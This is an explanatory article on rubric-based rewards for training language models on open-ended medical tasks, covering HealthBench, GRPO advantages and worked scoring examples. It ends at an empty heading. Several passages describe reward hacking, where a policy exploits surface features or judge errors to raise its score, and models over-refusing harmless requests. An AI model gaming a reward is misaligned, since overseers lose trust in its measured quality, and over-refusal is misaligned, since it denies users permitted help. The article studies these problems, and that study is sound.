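# Rubric-based rewards and incremental training for open-ended tasks in language models

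## What a rubric reward is and how it trains a model

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt. Each criterion has a weight, which is the number of points an answer gains by meeting it, or loses if the weight is negative. The idea comes from education, where teachers grade essays this way. Since 2025, AI laboratories and universities have used rubrics to train language models with reinforcement learning. The model being trained produces answers, a second language model checks each one against the rubric, and the answer's total points become its reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The method is used for open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer that a program could look up, and has been tested mainly on medical consultation.

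The model being trained is called the policy, and one answer sampled from it during training is called a rollout. Each rollout receives one number as its reward. Training uses only how these numbers compare, not the reasons an answer was good, so the result depends heavily on how the rollouts are scored.

### Checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions, and rewarded only a correct final answer and the required format, without grading the reasoning. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its result in a set place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, the training system could run the code against test cases. During 10,400 training steps,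 each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no human judgment beyond the answer key, and the rule applies the same standard throughout training.

A parent's question about a baby's fever has no single correct answer. Good replies differ in wording, order and emphasis, and a reply can be right about thermometers but omit the need for a doctor. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that open-ended requests have several valid answers, any of which may satisfy only parts of the request. In medicine, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, point to safety, empathy and appropriateness, whose relative importance varies from patient to patient. This makes it hard to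 write a single formula for a good consultation. DeepSeek-AI reported that dependable rewards are also difficult to build for tasks outside medicine, such as writing, and for these it used human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Reward models learned from preferences

The older solution was to ask people which answers they liked and train a model to predict their choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired a team of 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, to rank from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A reward model, in their case a language model with 6 billion parameters whose output is a single number, then learned to reproduce the rankings. For a prompt $x$,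 a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores thus has a definite meaning. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance.

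This works wherever people can compare two answers, so it applies to far more than mathematics. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from noisy data. Its scores also come without reasons, so a lower score might reflect a missing warning or just a dull tone.

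*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, adds that preference models tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. A policy under training can learn to exploit those features, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and it is why DeepSeek-AI didn't use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks. In the later training of the final DeepSeek-R1 model, it used preference rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because its researchers found that using them for longer could lead to hacking.

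### Criteria, weights and a judge

A rubric replaces a single opaque score with a set of small questions. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require that a rubric's criteria be written in plain language, be explicitly organised, divide quality into independent units, and be checkable in a way that another evaluator could repeat. They also distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic judgement gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric grades several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic criterion permits only yes or no. Rubric rewards in medicine mostly use atomic criteria, such as "Recommends urgent assessment".

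During training, a language model called the judge receives the prompt, the answer and a criterion, and returns yes or no depending on whether the answer meets the criterion. (Some papers call it a verifier or a grader.) The aggregation is the rule that combines these decisions into one reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the policy, the judge, the aggregation and whatever generates the rubric as separate parts of the system. This separation is useful because each part can fail even when the others work.

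Wang and colleagues use the plainest aggregation, a signed sum. For a prompt $q$ and a rollout $o$,

$$R(q,o) = \sum_j w_j z_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Positive weights go to good clinical behaviour and negative weights to unsafe or misleading advice. OpenAI's HealthBench test scores medical answers in much the same way, with weights between −10 and 10, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out.

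Other groups vary the rule. Gunjal and colleagues give every prompt its own rubric (a prompt-specific rubric) and divide the points by the sum of the weights, which makes rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. They also word their warnings positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that only a safe answer earns those points. Alternatively, they give the judge the entire list and ask it to combine the criteria into a single rating. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) keeps negative weights and divides by the sum of the positive ones.

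Gunjal and colleagues observe that a checkable answer is mathematically the simplest possible rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and an exact match or a test run in place of the judge's opinion. In practice, though, a language model can easily misread a paragraph of medical advice, which is not a risk when a rule compares two numbers. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the drawback of extending rubrics beyond checkable domains is that the reward comes to depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

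### From rewards to advantages

Most of the work on rubric rewards trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model of about the policy's own size to predict how much reward to expect, and then compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO does away with that model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*) and uses the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

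$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives this same advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update makes those tokens more likely in similar contexts, and if it is negative, less likely.

Two devices keep the steps small. Let $\rho_i$ be the ratio of a rollout's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes the quantity that training maximises as

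$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

averaged over prompts. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for instance, an answer with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference copy.

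### A worked example

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. A fever at that age can be a sign of serious infection, so the rubric gives most weight to advising urgent medical assessment. The policy produces four answers, A to D, and the judge marks them as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges urgent medical assessment | +8 | yes | yes | no | no |
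| Asks about feeding | +5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Advises waiting at home | −8 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 13 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.23 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −1.56 |

The mean reward is 7.25. The squared distances from it add up to 86.75. Dividing by the number of answers, four, gives about 21.69, and the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.66. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses this formula. Dividing by three instead would give 5.38 and shrink all four advantages in the same proportion. Training now makes A more likely and D much less likely, as it should.

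B and C tie at eight points, which is less reassuring. B sends the parent to a doctor and does nothing else. C earns five plus three points for asking about feeding and explaining the thermometer, but it omits urgent care. Both score slightly above the mean, so the update makes C a little more likely too. D's points for feeding and temperature exactly cancel its penalty for dangerous advice, so it scores zero, the same as an empty response.

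The tie occurs because the points are added before the answers are compared. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that answers with equal totals receive equal GRPO advantages, even if they earned their points on different criteria. The weights therefore determine every trade-off between criteria, including those the rubric's writer never considered. If urgent assessment were worth 10 points instead of 8, B's advantage would be +0.32 and C's −0.05, and training would push C down slightly.

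*GDPO* (2026) proposes a different fix, normalising each reward separately across the group before adding them. This preserves distinctions that summing first erases, but they aren't necessarily the right ones. If each criterion in the fever example counts as a separate reward, and the weights apply after normalisation, C scores about 2.5 and B about 1.0. Three of the four answers asked about feeding, so B's failure to ask is unusual within the group and lowers its score sharply.

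Some changes to the scoring do not affect the advantages. Dividing all four rewards by 16, the total of the positive weights, leaves the advantages unchanged because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Replacing "advises waiting at home" at −8 with "does not advise waiting at home" at +8 adds eight points to every answer, but subtracting the mean removes them. Normalization can also remove the size of the difference between rewards. *GDPO* shows that two answers with rewards of 0 and 1 receive the same advantages under GRPO as two answers with rewards of 0 and 2.

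A single error by the judge can change which answers training encourages. If the judge wrongly credits C with urging urgent assessment, C's reward rises to 16, the highest in the group, and its advantage becomes +1.11. B's advantage falls to −0.21, so training discourages B, the answer that did send the child to a doctor.

The sum also limits how much the policy can learn from a single group. Wang and colleagues claim that their reward supports credit assignment at the level of single criteria. The judge does decide each criterion separately, but the policy receives only the total. As *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric* notes, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, with no attribution to individual criteria. If no criterion covered a careless sentence about medication in answer A, that sentence would gain the same +1.23 as the advice to see a doctor. Over many groups, useful sentences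 should be reinforced more because they appear more often in answers that score well, but a bad habit that regularly accompanies high-scoring answers will also be reinforced.

### When every answer scores the same

If all four fever answers had earned the same score, whether 8 points or 0, each would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* explains that in GRPO generally, the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so a group with equal scores contributes nothing, however many of its answers were wrong. With zero spread, the formula also divides zero by zero. Wang and colleagues deal with this by discarding any group in which the highest and lowest rewards are too close together.

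Discarding groups protects the update but wastes the prompts. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Carelessly narrowing a vague question can introduce invented references that no model can verify, so every answer fails and training receives no signal. A criterion that every answer already meets also provides no signal.

A criterion's pass rate, the share of sampled answers that meet it, determines how likely a group of answers is to contain both successes and failures. At a pass rate of 50%, a group of 16 answers will almost certainly contain both. At 1% or 99%, only about 15% of such groups will. The pass rate also changes as the policy improves, so a criterion that separated good answers from bad ones early in training may no longer do so later. Wang and colleagues report that rubric rewards often saturate quickly in this way. Part of their response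 is incremental training, in which each stage starts from the best model of the previous stage.

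## From fixed principles to physicians' criteria, 2022 to May 2025

Language models were judging other models' answers by written rules a few years before anyone used physicians' criteria as a reward. The first rules were short and general, and the same list applied to every request.

### One list for every answer

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a list of about ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution. They gave a model requests meant to provoke harmful answers, such as asking for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and then had it criticise its own answer using a principle from the list and rewrite it. They repeated this for several rounds, drawing a principle at random each time, and then trained a model to imitate the final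 versions.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picked the better one according to a principle. These choices and human judgements of helpfulness were used to train a preference model like the one Ouyang and colleagues had built for InstructGPT. That model's score was the reward, so the principles influenced the policy only indirectly. Crowdworkers still preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human labels for harm. The method also made the aims of training easier to inspect, since people could read ten principles instead of trying to infer the aims from tens of thousands of labels.

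Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a guideline like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Their team at OpenAI wanted to control exactly which requests a model refuses and in what tone. They broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology". A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ was

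$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a probability derived from the grader's verdicts, and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights by computer. For each prompt they generated four answers of known quality, for instance one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one with forbidden content, and adjusted the weights so that better answers beat worse ones by at least one point. When they set the weights by hand instead, the model generally refused more harmless requests.

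Members of the team then compared three models on 353 prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided forbidden content 97.3% of the time and complied with 97.0% of the harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels never produced forbidden content, but it refused 15% of the harmless requests. On F1, which combines the two rates, the rule-trained model scored 97.1 and the human-label model 91.7. A model with no safety training scored 95.8, so the rules helped only slightly on these prompts. They helped more on 790 unsafe prompts from the public WildChat collection, where a separate safety classifier passed 95% of the rule-trained model's answers and 86% of the untrained model's.

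The experiment also showed how a reward model can fail to learn the rules it is meant to enforce. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had not properly learned that refusing them was wrong. The team had to add refusals to the data by hand and train again. A rule applied directly during training penalises such a refusal as soon as it appears, but this depends on a capable grader. The smallest grader judged propositions correctly 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while the largest was correct 94% of the time.

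Neither list would have helped the parent of the feverish six-week-old much. Judging correctly which of answers B and C is "less harmful" requires already knowing that fever at that age is an emergency. Mu and colleagues' propositions are precise about apologies and judgemental language, but the only one that would cover an answer's medical content is "Helpful", which concerns whether the response is complete and accurate. A complete answer about the baby urges immediate assessment, while one about a stiff neck explains posture and lists a few warning signs. Adding more general rules doesn't solve this, because what one patient needs is irrelevant to the next. Mu and colleagues expected trouble with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where stating explicit rules would take considerable effort.

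### How physicians wrote the criteria

OpenAI made that effort for medicine with HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In a LinkedIn post that the outlet quotes, Ethan Goh of Stanford wrote that older medical tests, many of them multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams, had become less useful because models were scoring close to 100%. Each HealthBench conversation instead ends with a message from the user, and the model has to write the next reply in free text.

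The conversations are simulated. OpenAI generated some with language models, collected others from people trying to make models fail, and selected for difficulty. The users include patients and clinicians, and the conversations span 49 languages and 26 specialties.

The main change from the earlier lists is that physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of one, for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The user wants to fix their posture and doubts that the pain is an emergency. An answer gains nine points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and six for advising less texting and more calls. It loses five if it fails to advise seeing a professional if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. Because this last criterion describes an omission, the judge has to answer "yes" when the advice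 is missing.

These criteria settle in advance much of what a general principle leaves to the judge, but they also reflect the preferences of whoever wrote them. An answer that suggests holding the phone at eye level, which is sensible advice, earns nothing under the texting criterion. The criterion's writer explains that less texting means less bending, but not why advising less texting is worth six points rather than two. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark with criteria drawn from clinical guidelines, objects more broadly that people wrote and weighted every HealthBench item without a transparent rationale, and that nothing formally links the items to the strength of the medical evidence.

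OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe as follows.

| Theme | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | Recognises urgent cases and sends the user to care, without raising false alarms |
| Context-seeking | Notices missing details and asks for them |
| Global health | Fits advice to local diseases, norms and resources |
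| Health data tasks | Summarises notes, interprets laboratory results or drafts documents accurately |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Suits its language to a layperson or a professional |
| Responding under uncertainty | Admits doubt where the case or the evidence is unclear |
| Response depth | Gives as much detail as the task needs and no more |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, which describe the skill it tests: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Themes describe the whole conversation, so a fever question in the emergency theme can have one criterion on accuracy and another on completeness. The labels don't record the medical specialty, so Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, had to screen all 5,000 conversations and ask three clinicians to review the candidates to find the 610 on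 mental health.

Each criterion is answered yes or no. Google Research developed rubrics of this kind, which it called Precise Boolean, by breaking rubrics with graded scales into a much larger number of yes/no questions. It reasoned that simple questions leave less room for personal interpretation, so raters answer more consistently even though there are more questions.

### The score and its floor

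The score for one answer is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. For conversation $i$, with weights $w_{ij}$ and the judge's verdicts $z_{ij}$,

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},0)}$$

The denominator counts only positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1 however many penalties the rubric contains. The positive weights in the fever rubric add up to 16, so answer A, with 13 points, scores 0.81. B and C score 0.50 each, and D scores 0. A fifth answer that only advised waiting at home would score −8/16, or −0.50.

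The formula doesn't break the tie between B and C, but a case from HealthBench shows how physicians can prevent such ties. A clinician describes a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor and whose blood pressure is dropping. Ravichandran and colleagues ran their company's medical assistant on the case, and it recommended fluids and more clotting factor but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help.

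| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | no | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−3 of 25** |

The score is −0.12. If the same answer had opened with an instruction to call the emergency team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. With the instruction at the end, it would have avoided the penalty but missed the bonus, scoring 7/25, or 0.28. One sentence can therefore change the score by 20 points in a rubric whose maximum is 25. A similar penalty would separate the two fever answers. If their rubric had an extra criterion of −8 for failing to urge assessment, B would stay at 0.50 and C would fall to 0.

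A model's overall score on the test is its average score across conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* notes that each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. OpenAI's reference code then clips the average, replacing a value below 0 with 0 and a value above 1 with 1. Flathers and colleagues follow this order, but Ravichandran and colleagues describe clipping each answer's score before averaging.

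Clipping negative scores to 0 before averaging can give a higher result than averaging first. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on one conversation and −0.4 on another. Averaging first gives 0.1. Clipping first turns the −0.4 into 0 and gives 0.3, so a dangerous answer scores the same as a blank one. If Ravichandran and colleagues calculated their own product's results as they describe, those results are too high to compare with scores from OpenAI's code. Clipping the average also hides how far below zero it was. Flathers and colleagues report exactly 0 for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo on 119 difficult mental-health conversations, but its average before clipping could have been slightly or far below zero.

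### The Consensus and Hard subsets

OpenAI published two smaller versions along with the full test. One of them, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which several physicians validated. One criterion, for example, requires an emergency referral to come early and be clear. According to AiNews, a criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of the physicians who reviewed it agreed that it fits. This is a compromise between the earlier fixed lists and the fully individual rubrics, since the wording is general but physicians decide case by case where it applies. OpenAI intended this version to measure errors that a good model should almost never make.

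HealthBench Hard contains the 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models of the time, so low scores at launch were partly due to how the conversations were selected. The subset is useful mainly because it leaves room for improvement, so much of the later work on rubric rewards reports results on it.

### Checking the judge against physicians

HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rather than physicians, to grade answers, with a separate call for each criterion, so its scores depend on how accurate GPT-4.1's verdicts are. To check those verdicts, OpenAI had physicians grade answers as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting data as 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case.

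Simple agreement would be a poor measure here, because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI used macro F1 instead. F1 for "met" is high when most of the judge's "met" verdicts are right and the judge finds most of the cases that physicians marked "met". Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so both verdicts carry equal weight, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes for its own Chinese medical benchmark. On pooled verdicts, a judge that always answered "met" would get a macro F1 of about 0.44.

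GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and the average physician, compared with the other physicians, scored 0.65. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites these figures from OpenAI and reports a score of 0.62 from running the same check on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So GPT-4.1 predicts a physician's verdict at least as well as another physician does. This is a real achievement for an automatic judge, but it is easy to overstate because the physicians' own score is low.

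The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. At that rate, two physicians grading one answer on ten criteria would differ on about two of them. Disagreement was higher in emergency referrals (25.8%), the theme of both the fever and the haemophilia examples, and highest in context-seeking (30.0%). Careless or unusually strict graders explain little of this. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that a physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%.

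In the same analysis, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded as in clear cases, but no higher when medicine has no settled answer. Specifying the conversations better should therefore improve the test by reducing disagreement, but only modestly, because missing context explained only about 3% of the total variation.

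The check also used only the 34 consensus criteria, which physicians had already vetted, and not the tens of thousands of others, such as the neck-pain rule about texting. Physicians judged only whether an answer met a criterion, so their verdicts can't show whether a missed emergency referral deserves ten points or five.

Scores also depend on the judge. Flathers and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same answers, which 20 models had given to the mental-health conversations. The average score was 0.52, but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded about 0.08 above the average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 0.05 below it. The three judges still ranked the 20 models in almost the same order. A HealthBench score therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it, but a ranking by a single judge is fairly reliable.

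### Scores at launch, and physicians' own answers

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 led the full test at launch with 60%, almost twice the 32% of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. xAI's Grok 3 reached 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%. On Hard, the best models scored 32%, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). Grok 3 fell to 23%, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19%, and GPT-4.1 from 48% to 16%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2%. GPT-5 later reached 46% on Hard, Ravichandran and colleagues note. The earlier scores seem reproducible, as Flathers and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 Hard conversations and got 15.7%.

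An average score can hide a rare but dangerous reply, and a patient usually reads only one reply. OpenAI therefore also measured the quality of a model's worst answer to a question. It reported large improvements in its newer models but said more improvement was needed.

HealthBench's comparison of models with physicians drew the most attention. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to HealthBench conversations, some on their own and some by editing a model's answer. Physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models improved those answers' scores, while physicians who wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians' answers and matched or beat them on all five axes. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), claimed that models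 "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark".

The last part of that sentence limits the claim considerably. OpenAI acknowledged that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in chat-style messages, so the test measures a form of writing that may suit models better. The scoring rule probably adds to the effect. An answer earns points for every listed item it mentions and loses none for length unless a criterion penalises it. A physician who types three sentences telling the parent to take the baby to hospital now may have given the best possible advice and still miss the points for feeding and thermometers. The comparison shows that models cover more of what physicians wrote down as desirable, but not that a patient would fare better with the model, because nobody in the test examined or treated anyone.

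### Why the test could become a reward

HealthBench already did nearly everything a reward function has to do. It gave any free-text answer a numerical score without needing a reference answer or a human reader. Its criteria were specific to each prompt, which addressed the problem that had limited the earlier lists. They also gave partial credit, so answers that would all fail a single pass-or-fail verdict could still earn different rewards. OpenAI publicly released the conversations, criteria and code, so any group could copy the format.

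Some details of the test would have to change for training. Clipping each answer's score at zero would give an answer at −0.50 the same reward as one at 0, so training would not favor a useless reply over a dangerous one. Training would also require more calls to the judge. With ten criteria and 16 rollouts per prompt, one call per criterion comes to 160 calls each time a prompt comes up.

The judge's errors are a harder problem. In a test, many of them cancel out over 5,000 conversations, which helps explain why three judges of different strictness could agree on a ranking. During training, GRPO cancels an error only if it is the same for every rollout in the group. If a judge wrongly gave credit for a vague mention of "seeking care if needed", the policy would be rewarded for writing that phrase and would write it more often. The macro F1 of 0.71 was measured on answers that had not been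 trained against that judge, so it does not show how accurate the judge would be after a policy had spent thousands of steps learning what it accepts.

The most immediate obstacle was getting enough criteria. Training on HealthBench's own conversations would spoil it as a test, since a high score could then reflect familiarity with its 5,000 rubrics. A laboratory that wants to keep the test needs other training prompts, each with its own rubric, and a cheaper way to write those rubrics than recruiting 262 physicians.

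## Criteria become the reward, summer 2025

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a language model, rather than physicians, write the rubrics. They gave the model a question and a reference answer, asked it to list what a good reply should contain, and used the resulting rubrics as rewards in GRPO training. They presented the work at ICLR 2026. Two other groups published related methods the same summer, one for following detailed instructions and one for writing and conversation.

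### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

An expert or a stronger model had written the reference answer, which supplied the expert knowledge for the rubric. The rubric-writing model had to turn this answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without medical knowledge could check it. For example, a criterion about the best scan for a suspected stone had to name the scan.

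The model also gave each criterion one of four labels, and Gunjal and colleagues assigned a fixed weight to each label.

| Label | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Mistakes or omissions that are common for this question | 0.9 |

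These weights replaced the numbers the model had proposed, which ranged from 1 to 5 for the first three labels and were −1 or −2 for pitfalls. The change matters most for pitfalls, because a pitfall counted at most half as much as an essential fact on the model's scale but nearly the same in training.

GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 20,166 medical questions and o3-mini for 20,625 science questions. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum. The questions averaged about 50 words and many read like exam questions, unlike HealthBench's conversations.

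One of them concerns how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends giving only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. Suppose one reply calculates the total correctly and recommends all 780, while another recommends about 150 and explains the danger but shows no working. A judge might mark them like this, with the criteria shortened.

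| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps that give 780 mEq | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit as a reason for caution | 0.3 | no | no |
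| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Share of 5.3 points** | | **0.45** | **0.49** |

The dangerous reply scores almost as well as the safe one because three of the criteria reward arithmetic. The figure of 150 also comes from the reference answer, so a reply that recommends another cautious dose would lose a full point. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reference affects the quality of the rubric.

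The last criterion is a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, but their published rubric for this question has "Does not mention the risks", and they instruct the rubric-writing model to use that kind of phrasing. With a weight of +0.9, the negative version would reward a reply for omitting the warning.

### Two ways to combine the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues compared two aggregation rules. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

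$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ is the answer, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion of weight 1, the formula reduces to $r = c_1$. If that criterion is that the answer matches the known solution, this is the reward for a checkable answer.

In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the answer and the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Each rollout therefore needs one call to the judge instead of seven or eight. The rating can also reflect interactions between criteria, such as a wrong dose making a correct calculation worthless.

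The drawback is that nobody can see how the judge reached its rating. The ratings are also coarse. Each prompt has 16 rollouts but only ten possible ratings, so some rollouts must tie.

### What training with rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, for 300 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They also trained versions without prompt-specific rubrics. In one, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without guidance. In another, it rated each answer against the reference. A third used the same four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, for every prompt.

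Implicit aggregation gave the best results. Models trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained with unguided ratings, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The four general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, they miss what each question needs. Explicit aggregation also improved on the untrained model, but the researchers found its fixed weights brittle and hard to tune.

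GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers in this main comparison, so some of the policy's gain may reflect the judge's mistakes and biases. The version trained on unguided ratings had the same judge and therefore a similar advantage, which makes the comparison fairer. But HealthBench grades by criteria, much as the rubric reward did, and this could still favour the rubric-trained policy. The GPQA gain is much smaller but less affected by these problems, because it depends mostly on whether the policy picked the right letter.

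Gunjal and colleagues also argue that rubrics help weak judges most. They took 3,027 good answers to HealthBench questions, had o3 write a worse version of each, and had judges of different sizes score both. Every judge picked the better answer more often with the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most, though the results were less regular in training.

| Judge during training | Score with rubric | Score with unguided rating |
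|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Rubrics improved the weakest judge, which had 7 billion parameters, by almost five points, but the next larger one by only 0.1. However, the benefit didn't shrink steadily as judges grew.

### Who has to write the criteria

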